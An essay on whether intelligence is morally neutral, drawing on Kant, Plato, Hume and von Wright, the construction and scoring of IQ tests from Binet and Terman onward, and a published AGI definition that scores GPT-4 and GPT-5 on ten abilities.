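# Is Intelligence Morally Neutral? IQ Tests, Definitions of Intelligence, and Intelligence as Power

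## What it would mean for intelligence to be morally neutral

Intelligence, in ordinary use, is the capacity to learn, to reason and to work out what to do when habit supplies no answer. A person or system has a capacity whether or not they use it, and whatever they use it for. Psychologists estimate human intelligence with IQ tests, which compare a person with others of the same age. Artificial intelligence researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. Many people regard intelligence as morally neutral, meaning neither good nor bad in itself. Yet they also use "intelligent" as praise and "stupid" as an insult, and philosophers since Plato have disagreed about what kind of praise "intelligent" is.

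The usual case for neutrality starts from the fact that the same skill can serve good or bad ends. A physician and a poisoner may both know which substances stop a heart, at what dose, how quickly, and what reverses the effect. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant compared the rules by which a physician makes a patient healthy with the rules by which a poisoner reliably kills one. He wrote that, as rules, they are "of equal worth" because each achieves its aim perfectly. He called these rules imperatives of skill, which specify how to achieve an end regardless of whether the end is good. He thought that parents concentrate on such skills because they cannot know which ends a child will later take up, and that they commonly neglect to train the child's judgement about which ends are worth having.

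### Four senses of "neutral"

"Is intelligence neutral?" combines at least four questions, which concern content, measurement, motivation and effects. People who answer it differently may therefore be answering different questions. For example, one person might say the shared pharmacology is neutral because knowledge of doses is only knowledge, while another says it isn't because it saves a great many lives. These two need not disagree about anything.

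An ability is neutral in content if its definition does not mention good ends. Pharmacological skill is neutral in this sense if it means knowing substances and what they do to a body, but medical skill is not if it means the ability to heal, since healing is a good end.

A separate issue is whether value judgements decide what goes into a test. A board that licenses physicians cannot ask about every substance, so it will ask about antibiotics and overdoses and probably leave out how to hide a poison from a coroner. Chemistry determines which answers are right, but the board chooses its questions based on a view of what the skill is for.

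Another question is whether greater intelligence changes what a person wants. Someone who studies poisons closely may come to find poisoning repugnant, or may only get better at it. A definition of intelligence cannot settle this, just as the definition of alcohol doesn't include the fact that drinking makes some people quarrelsome. Even if intelligence has no moral content by definition, it could still tend to improve or corrupt the aims of those who have it.

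The effects of a capacity are what changes in the world because particular people have it. If nearly everyone who learns pharmacology goes on to treat the sick, teaching it widely does a great deal of good, even if the knowledge has no moral content and changes nobody's aims. Pharmacology would then be neutral in content and motivation but not in its effects.

Intelligence can also be neutral in its effects but not in its content. Aristotle distinguished mere cleverness from practical wisdom, which includes choosing good ends as well as effective means. Practical wisdom is therefore not neutral in content, but a practically wise prisoner in solitary confinement may have no effect on the outside world.

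The effects of intelligence may also differ from one person to the next. Answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, the philosopher Louise Antony (2006) wrote that "school intelligence", the kind that IQ tests measure, helps someone who sincerely tries to be good build a consistent set of principles, test them on new cases and think clearly when matters get complicated. It also helps someone selfish or cruel construct clever but bogus excuses. She offered this as a plausible observation, without data. If she is right, whether intelligence improves conduct "on the whole" depends on the mix of characters in a population as much as on intelligence.

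### A good reasoner and a good person

Calling someone intelligent means, roughly, that they reason well. "Well" is a word of praise, but the praise need not be moral. Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) gives a logical reason for distinguishing praise in general from moral praise. Some adjectives can be separated from their nouns, so a red book is a book and is also red. "Big" doesn't work this way, because a big flea is not a big animal. Geach argued that "good" is like "big". If I can see that a distant object is red, and a sharp-eyed but colour-blind friend can see that it is a car, together we can work out that it is a red car. We couldn't work out that it is a good car by combining observations like this, because nobody can tell that a thing is good without knowing what sort of thing it is.

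On this view, nothing is simply good. A thing is good as a member of some kind, such as a knife, a stomach or a burglar, and a speaker who calls a man a good burglar is not recommending him. In Geach's most useful example here, a chess move is a human act, but a good chess move is not for that reason a good human act. Likewise, a good reasoner can be a bad person.

In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), G. H. von Wright argues that the standard for calling something good of its kind is very often a purpose rather than morality. If a man carving meat wants smooth slices, it follows logically that the knife that cuts more smoothly is the better one. That a sharper knife cuts more smoothly is a causal fact, and he could be wrong about it. So "this is the better knife" is an evaluation that is also true or false. "Good of its kind" evaluates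 a thing by stating a fact about how well it serves a purpose. This matters for the argument about intelligence because people tend to assume that a word must either state a fact or express approval.

Von Wright's remarks on doctors complicate the opening example, because some roles are defined partly by a beneficial purpose. Doctors exist to cure the sick, and if they did not, our idea of a good doctor would be quite different. Brilliant results at medical school therefore don't prove that someone is a good doctor. Likewise, the poisoner may be as good a pharmacologist as the physician, but that doesn't make him as good a doctor. Part of the dispute over intelligence is whether the word implies a beneficial purpose, as "doctor" does, or only a skill, as "pharmacologist" does.

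Von Wright placed intelligence in a slightly different group, under what he called the goodness of faculties, along with sight and memory. Nobody needs to be a chess player, but he noted in a later chapter, *Virtue*, that faculties are part of the equipment for a normal life and that losing one can be disastrous. I suspect this is why praise for intelligence sounds much weightier than praise for a tennis stroke, since almost everyone has to reason and is better off for doing it well. That makes intelligence good *for* its owner, which is still not moral goodness. Von Wright refused to class the virtues with good memory or reasoning. He held that virtues are traits of character and that they come into play in choices where somebody's good is at stake. He observed that a commander can have all the virtues of a great general without our wishing to call him virtuous.

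### Plato's rogue and Kant's talents of mind

The neutral view is much older than this vocabulary. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates compares the intellect to eyesight (518e-519a, trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930). He says that other excellences of the soul come from habit and practice, but the excellence of thought never loses its power and becomes useful or harmful depending on the direction in which it turns. His evidence is the man people call bad but smart, or a "clever rogue" in Benjamin Jowett's older translation. This man's soul sees very keenly whatever interests it, but its vision serves evil, so "the sharper its sight the more mischief it accomplishes."

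This passage involves two of the four senses. The rogue's sharpness is neutral in motivation, because it does not turn him towards better things, but it is not neutral in its effects, because it increases the harm he does. Plato goes on to say that if someone had freed the same man in childhood from the "leaden weights" of appetite, he would have seen what is real and true just as keenly with the same faculty. Plato gives education the job of redirecting the gaze. His claim is only about the faculty of sight, so it leaves open whether anyone who came to see the good could remain a rogue.

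Kant opened the first section of the *Groundwork* with a more general argument. He asked whether talents of mind such as "understanding, wit, the power of judgment" are good without limitation (4:393). The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Something is good without limitation only if it is good whatever else it goes together with.
2. Talents of mind are gifts that a will makes use of.
3. When the will that uses them is not good, they can become extremely evil and harmful.
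4. So talents of mind are not good without limitation, and their worth depends on the will behind them.

Kant thought that only a good will is good without qualification. Its worth lies in its willing, so it would keep that worth even if bad luck or a lack of means prevented it from achieving anything.

Kant's position is better described as conditional value than as neutrality. He said that talents such as intelligence are without doubt good in some respects and worth wishing for, but that they can be very bad when a bad person uses them. He went further about self-control and sober reflection, writing that a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him both more dangerous and directly more abominable in our eyes.

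The third step is the most open to attack. A critic can grant that a clever poisoner does more harm than a stupid one and still maintain that cleverness is a good thing badly used. Kant also applies his test unevenly. He counts the harm people do with their talents against the worth of those talents, but he doesn't count the harm a well-meaning fool does against the worth of the good will. He would reply that talents are for use and a will is not, but that might not persuade someone who doesn't already accept the special standing of the will.

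### Hume's objection

In *Of some Verbal Disputes*, an appendix to his enquiry into morals, Hume denied that there was a line worth drawing between talents and virtues. He rejected three ways of telling them apart. Virtues are not all voluntary, since courage and patience depend little on choice. They are not the only qualities that lead to action, since prudence and discernment, which are intellectual, obviously influence conduct too. Nor do they all belong to the heart and come with feeling, as industry and frugality show. He also observed that remembering one's own stupidity stings much as remembering one's misconduct does, and that nobody says, except ironically, that a man has great virtue but is "an egregious blockhead".

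Hume is convincing that ordinary esteem extends to intellect and that the boundary between intellectual and moral qualities is blurred. But this may not make esteem for intellect *moral*, and his own historical cases suggest some caution. He quotes Guicciardini on Pope Alexander VI, who had singular capacity and judgement and admirable prudence, "infinitely overbalanced" by his avarice, faithlessness and cruelty. On this view, ability counts in a person's favour even when he is a monster. Kant's view implies that ability can count against him instead, so that a prudent Alexander is worse than a foolish one.

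This difference can be tested as an account of how people judge others. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart* (2016), predicted that people would always welcome moral traits in others but would value competence, which in their scheme includes intelligence, much less in immoral people. In an earlier experiment, observers thought worst of highly competent wrongdoers, but the competent characters also succeeded in their aims, so the observers may have been reacting to the outcome. Landy and his colleagues therefore described only traits, and found across four studies that how positively people view competence depends on the morality of the person who has it. In one experiment, which Alice Walton described in *Morality* (2016), participants who imagined immoral acquaintances preferred them to be less competent.

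This pattern fits Kant's view better than Hume's, but it does not fully support Kant. Landy and colleagues explain it by self-protection. We use people's morality to judge what they intend and their competence to judge how likely they are to achieve it, so we see a capable enemy as dangerous. This is a judgement about effects, and one could share it and still think, with Hume, that the enemy's intelligence is admirable.

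### Why it matters for tests and for AI

John Rawls, describing the kind of person whose moral judgements deserve trust, put intelligence first and explained it as the ability that intelligence tests are designed to measure. *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, which adapts Rawls's account, objects that such tests rely heavily on skill with numbers, which has no clear bearing on most moral reasoning. It makes an exception for logical competence, such as spotting contradictions in one's own beliefs. Von Wright raised the related question of whether a higher score *constitutes* greater intelligence or is only a symptom of it. If the score is only a symptom, the tests can be wrong, but if intelligence is whatever the tests measure, any value judgement that went into choosing the questions becomes part of what the word means.

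*Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2018) found, in six studies with 1,567 participants, that people used what they knew about someone's morality to judge that person's competence. They did this even though they believed morality and competence were independent.

Inferring morality from intelligence is riskier with AI. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. Several of the studies told participants to understand intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, a definition with no moral content. Participants still assumed that intelligence affects moral motivation, expecting a more intelligent agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. When the researchers described a breakthrough that made an agent far more intelligent, expected moral motivation rose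 about twice as much for an AI as for a human (standardised effects of 1.07 and 0.56).

They might turn out to be right, since these experiments tested what people believe about machines, not how machines behave. Myers and Everett point to evidence that more capable AI models currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who trusts a system because it is clever may therefore be correct today for the wrong reason, and would be mistaken about an equally clever system whose developers had skipped that training.

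## How psychologists define intelligence and what IQ tests score

Myers and Everett gave people a definition of intelligence with no moral content, and people read moral content into it anyway. Psychologists have been defining human intelligence for more than a century. The simplest way to check whether their definitions have moral content is to ask whether a person must pursue a particular goal, or a good one, to count as intelligent.

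### Definitions from Binet onwards

The first modern intelligence test was developed to help French schools decide which children were too far behind for ordinary classes. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) looked for the mental faculty whose absence matters most in practical life. He ruled out sharp senses because Helen Keller was blind and deaf and obviously very intelligent, and memory because he was observing a girl who could remember far more than he could but whom he still classed as severely disabled. He settled on judgement, which he also called good sense, practical sense, initiative and the ability to adapt to circumstances.

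Binet's term "good sense" is praise, but he did not say what a sensible child should want. He also kept bad behaviour separate from low intelligence. People usually sorted struggling pupils into those of backward intelligence and the "unstable", who were turbulent and rebellious and whom some doctors called "moral imbeciles". Binet pointed out that the rebellious children were not necessarily less intelligent. He left them out of his study, partly for convenience, because telling a disturbed child from a merely undisciplined one would have taken a long separate investigation.

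A few years later, the definition came to include a goal. Terman (1916), in *The measurement of intelligence*, the manual for the American revision of Binet's test, attributes to Binet the view that intelligent thought keeps to a direction, criticises itself and makes adaptations "for the purpose of attaining a desired end". Terman compared this with rival definitions, such as William Stern's general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life, and concluded that they differed mainly in emphasis. None of these definitions requires the goal to be good, and Binet's requires only that it be desired.

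Edwin Boring gave the shortest definition in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923): "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a starting point until further observation justified a broader definition, and he wished psychologists had chosen a technical term instead of an everyday word. He also compared intelligence to power as physicists use the word, meaning the amount of work done in a given time, and special abilities to the machines that put that power to particular uses. An engine has the same horsepower whether it drives an ambulance or a getaway car, but Boring's definition of intelligence is only as neutral as the tests it relies on.

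David Wechsler, whose tests became the most widely used for adults, defined intelligence as the global capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's environment. This definition appears in *David Wechsler, PhD*, a page from the tests' publisher, Pearson. In *Review of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale–Fourth Edition*, Canivez (2010) found the fourth edition consistent with the "global capacity" Wechsler set out in 1939. Macmillan's *Measuring Intelligence*, a textbook chapter, paraphrases Wechsler's definition as effective, rational and goal-directed behaviour.

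A fraudster who picks his victims carefully, reasons soundly and never gets caught seems to meet all three of Wechsler's conditions. Excluding him on the grounds that fraud is irrational would take a philosophical theory that Wechsler's definition doesn't supply. The word "effectively" is the most likely to contain a hidden value judgement, because dealing effectively with an environment can mean fitting in with it. By ordinary standards, a dissident who goes to prison for her principles deals less effectively with her surroundings than a neighbour who keeps quiet. So if the definition favours anything, it favours worldly success rather than goodness.

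Linda Gottfredson drafted the closest thing to a joint position, a statement that 52 researchers signed and the journal *Intelligence* reprinted in 1997. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. It also mentions figuring out what to do. That phrase could refer to choosing ends, as when a graduate works out what to do with her life, or equally to choosing means, as when a burglar works out what to do about an alarm. The other abilities on the list would help both of them.

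### Building and scoring a test

Terman thought it unreasonable to demand a complete definition of intelligence before measuring it, since physicists had measured electric currents long before they understood them. Binet chose his tasks by trying each one on normal children of different ages and keeping it if the proportion who passed rose quickly with age. He also wanted children who seemed bright on other grounds to pass it more often than children of the same age who seemed dull. The choice of tasks therefore depended partly on the everyday notion of a bright child, with whatever praise that notion carries.

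The next stage is norming, which means giving the tasks to a sample that represents the population, so that individuals can be compared with it. Terman's main sample was about 1,000 children from schools in communities of average social standing, all within two months of a birthday. He excluded children born abroad. Over three rounds of revision, he moved tasks between age levels and changed the standard for passing until the median child of each age performed almost exactly at that age level. The average score was therefore 100 because Terman built the scale to produce it. He had much less evidence for adults: 30 businessmen, 150 unemployed migrants, 150 adolescent delinquents and 50 high-school students.

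Terman calculated IQ as a quotient. He divided a child's mental age (the age whose average performance the child matched) by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. This makes little sense for adults, because nobody expects a 60-year-old to solve twice as many puzzles as a 30-year-old. Modern tests use the standard deviation instead, which measures how widely scores spread around the average:

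IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average for the age group) ÷ standard deviation

If people a test-taker's age average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, a score of 62 is 1.2 standard deviations above average and gives an IQ of 118. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 44 scores above 130.

An IQ is therefore a position in a ranking. Binet wrote that his scale did not strictly measure intelligence but gave a classification, "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". The journalist Walter Lippmann complained that readers missed this because the results came as numbers, and in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) he warned them not to mistake a test for a foot rule or a pair of scales. Someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. If everybody in a country became better at reasoning, the average IQ would return to 100 as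 soon as the publisher renormed the test.

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. Boring reported that people who retake a test cannot change their scores very much, however hard they try, and that a different test puts them in nearly the same order. Scorers also have to agree with one another. Terman found that when ten people separately graded the vocabulary answers of 25 subjects, they differed by fewer than three words on average, out of about 60 that each subject attempted. None of this establishes construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. A tape measure gives very consistent readings of head size, but they would be a poor guide to how well people think.

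### The general factor, with numbers

Much of the case for construct validity rests on *g*, the general factor, which summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. A small invented example shows how it works. Suppose that a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, puzzles and arithmetic. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*, and the loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The rest of each score comes from something specific to that test. If these specific parts have nothing to do with one another, any two tests correlate only because both depend on *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

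- vocabulary and puzzles: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- puzzles and arithmetic: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Researchers work in the opposite direction, because they can observe the correlations but not *g*. To recover the loading for vocabulary, they can multiply its two correlations, divide by the remaining one, and take the square root. Here, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The squared loading, 0.64, is the share of the variation in vocabulary scores that *g* accounts for. Across the three tests, the average share is about half. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) reports a similar figure from current research, which attributes up to nearly half of the variation in real IQ scores to *g*.

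Suppose that people who know each test-taker well also rate that person's kindness, and that this rating correlates with none of the three tests. The rating's loading multiplied by 0.8 must then equal zero, so its loading is zero, and kindness contributes nothing to *g*. Adding the rating to the total anyway would give a worse estimate of *g*. With these numbers, the sum of the three tests, each on the same scale, correlates with *g* at 0.86, and including kindness lowers this to 0.80.

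This would happen no matter how accurate the rating was or how much kindness matters. Likewise, a measure of cruelty would get a positive loading if cruel people happened to do better on the tests. In that sense, *g* is about as neutral in content as a psychological concept can be.

But factor analysis, the statistical technique that extracts *g*, can only summarise the measurements researchers put into it. If they had started with ratings of kindness, honesty and patience, and these had correlated with one another, the analysis would have produced a factor for those too. Probably nobody would have called it intelligence, because researchers decide beforehand what counts as a mental test. Some psychologists want to study *g* instead of "intelligence" because they regard the boundaries of *g* as a matter of statistical observation. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that choosing the tasks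 already requires value judgements.

### Questions with a socially correct answer

Vocabulary and arithmetic items fit easily with the view that intelligence is morally neutral, but other items are harder to fit because their scoring rules reward a social or moral norm. Terman's manual is useful for examining these rules because it prints the questions with the answers examiners should accept.

One question for eight-year-olds is what to do "if a playmate hits you without meaning to do it". Children got credit only for excusing or overlooking the blow. Hitting back, telling one's mother and making the playmate apologise were all marked wrong. Another question is what to do after breaking something that belongs to someone else. Of 92 correct answers, 76 offered to make up for the loss, and the other 16 involved an apology. Children got no credit for only confessing, or for answering "Feel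 sorry" or "Be ashamed".

Terman included a question for ten-year-olds about what to say when someone asks your opinion of a person you don't know very well. Examiners gave credit for admitting that you don't know the person or declining to comment, but not for "I'd say they are nice", so the scoring favored discretion over friendliness.

Terman's test for five-year-olds contains an item he called aesthetic comparison. The examiner showed three pairs of drawn faces and asked, "Which of these two pictures is the prettiest?" To pass, a child had to choose the approved face in all three pairs. Some children laughed and pointed to the ugly one, apparently taking "pretty" to mean "funny", and Terman failed them for "a rather infantile tolerance of ugliness".

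A defender of the neutral reading can say that these items test whether children *know* the conventions around them, not whether they follow them. A clever bully, for example, would know to say that he would forgive his playmate. Terman's account of the comprehension questions supports this reading. He wrote that their purpose was to find out whether a child understands a situation and can give a pertinent reply, and he thought that saying what one ought to do in an imagined situation probably takes more intelligence than doing the right thing in a real one.

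The scoring of other items supports the same conclusion. When asked what to do before undertaking something very important, children got credit for making plans, taking advice, or even "Pray, if you are a Christian", but Terman listed "Do what is right" among the more or less absurd or irrelevant replies. Twelve-year-olds had to define pity, revenge, charity, envy and justice, and a good definition of revenge counted as much as a good definition of charity. On a question about being late for school, Terman told examiners to use their discretion, because going home to get a written excuse could be good policy if it saved the child from an extreme punishment. He wrote that children whose teachers impose absurd penalties are wise to take no risks, and he did not mention a duty to be punctual.

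But Terman made no such allowance for the playmate question. In a rough playground, a child who never hits back may get hit again, so retaliation could be a sensible means to a reasonable end. A child who knows the convention, rejects it for that reason and says so gets the same mark as a child who doesn't understand the question, so the mark doesn't distinguish disagreement with a norm from ignorance of it. These items are therefore not neutral in the measurement sense, even if the capacity they are meant to measure is.

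Failing one of these tests lowered a child's IQ only slightly. Terman put six tests at the five-year level and six at the eight-year level, so each was worth two months of mental age. If they otherwise performed exactly at their age, an eight-year-old who failed the comprehension questions would have lost about two IQ points, and a five-year-old who disagreed with the answer key about the faces would have lost just over three.

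The faces are more difficult to justify, because it is unclear what the child is supposed to know apart from what other people find pretty. Terman defended the item by pointing out that children's performance on it rose with general mental growth about as clearly as their performance on memory or language, though he admitted that nobody could have predicted this. That is good evidence that children come to share the standard as they mature, but not that the standard is correct. An arbitrary convention could produce the same pattern if older and brighter children were more likely to have learned it.

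Modern tests have dropped the faces but kept the comprehension questions. UBC Sauder's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS)* counts 15 tests in the fourth edition of Wechsler's adult scale, published in 2008. One of them, comprehension, asks about practical situations and social rules. It is supplementary, so the standard full-scale IQ usually does not depend on it. Publishers keep their items confidential to prevent coaching, so the norms in them are much harder for outsiders to examine than those in Terman's.

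### Who sets the problem?

People who want a plain, neutral definition often define intelligence as problem-solving capacity, but something is a problem only for someone who wants something. *Intellectual Assessment*, a chapter in an online textbook, gives problem-solving ability and the capacity for learning as one common definition, alongside much looser ones, including whatever we happen to value, as in a player's "basketball IQ". *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing*, an encyclopedia article, counts behaviour as intelligent to the extent that it is efficient and meets the demands of the situation. Those demands depend on what the people in the situation are trying to do.

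In an IQ test, the examiner sets the problem. Terman describes a test in which a five-year-old compares two boxes that look alike and says which is heavier. He notes that "the goal is furnished by the instruction" and that the child must keep it in mind and suppress other ideas, such as stacking the boxes or throwing them. A child who builds a tower instead fails, although she may be pursuing her own goal competently. The test depends on children's willingness to adopt an adult's goal. Binet wrote that it rests on "the good will of the subject", and he suggested sweets for those who refused to answer.

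Setting the same goal for everyone makes the scores comparable. It also leaves out whether a problem is worth solving, which is a separate question from how well someone solves it. In one test in Terman's manual, ten-year-olds had three minutes to name any 60 different words. Some intelligent children did badly because they spent their time thinking up long or unusual words, and adults sometimes did surprisingly badly too. Following the German psychologist Otto Bobertag, Terman explained that success takes "intellectual nonchalance", a readiness to ignore sense and get on with it. Thinking up unusual words was arguably a better use of the three minutes, but it lost the children marks because the test counted only how many words they named.

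A chemist who finds a cheap way to make cigarettes more addictive has solved a hard problem well, but the world would be better if he hadn't. An IQ test contains no questions about which problems to take up. To write one, test-makers would have to decide what is worth caring about and mark down people who disagree, and they couldn't defend that scoring as merely testing whether people know the local conventions. They avoid this difficulty by choosing the goals themselves, so their tests can't distinguish practical wisdom from the mere cleverness that Aristotle contrasted with it.

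Testers still have to choose the problems, and Lippmann thought they underestimated how hard this is. In *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests*, another article from the same year, he imagined a committee told to devise a one-hour test of everyone's true athletic ability for the whole of their athletic careers (Lippmann, 1922). Its members would include the football coach Walter Camp, the boxing promoter Tex Rickard and the golf writer Bernard Darwin. He considered this task no larger than what many well-known intelligence testers claimed to have done.

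### What test-makers say they leave out

Test-makers have often said that their tests omit a good deal. Terman wrote that Binet's scale makes "no pretense of testing the emotions or the will", except as far as these show up in the answers. He called them "extraneous factors" and added that they partly determine the direction in which people apply their intelligence. This is close to Plato's point about the rogue's eyesight, and it explicitly places the direction of the gaze outside what the test measures. Terman also denied that the scale could detect special talent for music, painting, mathematics or salesmanship, and he told examiners to interpret scores alongside other information, including a child's social and moral traits.

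He did not always keep to this modest view. He believed that marked intellectual deficiency very rarely goes with normal emotions and average strength of will, which is a claim about motivation. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) describes how he became a leading figure in the American eugenics movement. Still, he stated the test's limits clearly, and later researchers repeat them. The psychologist Ian Deary counts wisdom and altruism among the valued human qualities that intelligence tests do not measure.

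Boring noted that some army surgeons had low scores on the army's intelligence tests, but nobody doubted their competence, because they had the knowledge and skill that surgery takes. He concluded that they had probably reached that competence later in life than others. Wechsler thought that personality and other "non-intellective" factors even contribute to the development of intelligence itself. If he was right, scores may partly reflect persistence or confidence as well as reasoning, although nobody designed the tests to measure either one. That would make it harder to separate ability from motivation. But persistence, like speed, isn't a moral quality, because it can also help a swindler.

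### The same approach applied to AI

Some AI researchers have applied this approach to machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. The paper decides which abilities count using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through about a century of factor analysis. The theory puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and many narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a pattern, at the bottom.

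Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, and count a system that earns all 100 as AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
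| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since released much stronger models. But *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its machine scores from the 2025 table.

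An AGI score measures how much of a fixed set of tasks a system can do, rather than ranking it against other systems as an IQ ranks people. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, whereas loadings on *g* come from correlations. They also had to divide up the points within each ability, giving three points to English spelling, punctuation and usage together and one to planning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, notes that the theory of human abilities is older than the dispute about AGI and independent of it, but that people adapted the tests and chose the weights later, specifically for AI. The paper also credits the definition with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that a developer can't pass by selecting only the abilities at which its system excels.

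None of the ten abilities, or the narrower abilities under them, is a moral one. Planning, for example, means working out a series of actions that will achieve "a specific goal", whatever it is. The nearest thing to a moral ability is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and know. In the sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside have gone mouldy, and the system has to say whether Mary is likely to know this. It gets credit for answering that she isn't. A dishonest shopkeeper would need the same insight, and the system isn't asked whether anyone should tell Mary.

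Morality was already absent from the psychologists' list of abilities that the AI researchers adapted. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces the 16 broad human abilities in a standard table by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. They include smell, touch and the control of movement, but nothing like conscience or concern for others. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical and sensory abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs, and they built their own list of ten from the rest.

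Adding an eleventh, moral ability with the same weight as the others would not have changed the totals very much. GPT-5 would have scored between 52 and 61 per cent, depending on how well it did on the moral tasks. The larger change would have been that a system could not reach 100 per cent without being good at those tasks. Under the actual definition, a system can reach 100 per cent without them. It also needs no aims of its own, because the definition excludes autonomous agency, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes.

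## The argument that "intelligence" is an evaluative term

Neither the psychologists nor the AI researchers put a moral ability on their lists. Some philosophers deny that this makes intelligence neutral. They argue that intelligence is a thick concept, meaning that calling someone intelligent both describes and praises them. Anyone who measures intelligence therefore has to decide what deserves the praise.

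### Thick concepts

"Courageous" is a standard example of a thick concept. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, someone who calls Jane courageous describes her as willing to face risk and also evaluates her positively. Philosophers call "good" a thin concept because it evaluates her but hardly describes her, whereas "red" only describes. "Selfish" is an equally clear example of a thick concept, but it evaluates negatively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that not every bad act is selfish, because a selfish person must also give her own interests a certain priority over other people's.

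Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated. If they can, "selfish" means roughly "puts herself first to a certain degree, and is in some way bad for doing so", and someone who sees nothing wrong with selfishness can keep the description and drop the criticism. John McDowell argued against separability by imagining an outsider who does not understand the values of a community that calls certain behaviour lewd. If "lewd" had a purely descriptive core, the outsider could learn it and then predict which new cases the community would call lewd. McDowell thought that no outsider could do this without understanding the point of the evaluation.

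Defenders of separability can accept that the outsider would fail. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that calling a distribution "just" might mean it is good because it has certain properties, without specifying which ones. The outsider gets cases wrong because he doesn't know which properties matter, but the meaning still divides into "good" and a description. Other philosophers think the evaluation isn't part of the meaning and that people only tend to use the word to praise or condemn.

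The descriptive meaning of "intelligent" seems easier to separate from evaluation than that of "lewd". An examiner who doesn't admire cleverness can still score an IQ test accurately, and a detective can call a murderer intelligent without approving of him. But the examiner applies an answer key that somebody else wrote, and critics of neutrality focus mainly on how that person chose the questions.

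### Four premises

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li base much of their case on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. In *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence* (2002), she describes feminist philosophy of science as committed to the view that science neither is nor should be neutral among social and political values. Their argument about intelligence has four premises:

1. The word "intelligence" praises people's abilities as well as describing them.
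2. Values determine which abilities count as intelligence.
3. Researchers validate a test by showing that it predicts outcomes people care about.
4. The way institutions use a test affects later scores, which can make the test look more accurate than it is.

They conclude that nobody can measure intelligence without relying on ethical values, and that researchers should state these values openly instead of trying to avoid them.

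They use "ethical values" to cover any consideration about which actions are worth pursuing or which outcomes are worth bringing about. In this sense, von Wright's carver relies on an ethical value when he prefers smooth slices to ragged ones. The argument could therefore succeed without connecting intelligence with moral goodness.

### What kind of praise?

The best reply to the first premise is to accept it and ask what kind of praise it means. One of Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's examples of a thick concept is "open-minded", which they call a term of epistemic praise because people use it to approve of how someone forms beliefs. Such praise need not be moral, since a person can be open-minded about how to launder money.

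Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*, similarly argues that, in everyday use, being intelligent means being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the person making the judgement considers worth solving. He regards this as irreducibly normative because it means thinking well, not merely thinking, but his definition does not require the problems to be moral ones.

Some speakers do give "intelligent" moral content. Curry notes that many cultures treat earned success, and therefore intelligence, as a sign of virtue. He distinguishes thin models of intelligence, which may imply nothing about what an intelligent person believes or wants, from thick models, which can include wise desires. If he is right, "intelligent" is always an evaluative term, but whether the evaluation is moral depends on the speaker.

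### Who decides which abilities count?

The evidence that values affect what counts as intelligence is strongest when two communities disagree. Curry describes a study by Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in Usenge, Kenya, where more than 95 per cent of children had parasitic illnesses and treated themselves and others with herbal medicines. Their skill with these remedies did not correlate with their scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with their scores on a vocabulary test in English, the language of their schools. Many families did not particularly value formal schooling, and some people refused to take bookish children as apprentices. Curry imagines an American teacher who judges a child unintelligent and an uncle who judges the same child intelligent. He thinks neither is wrong, because they have different problems in mind.

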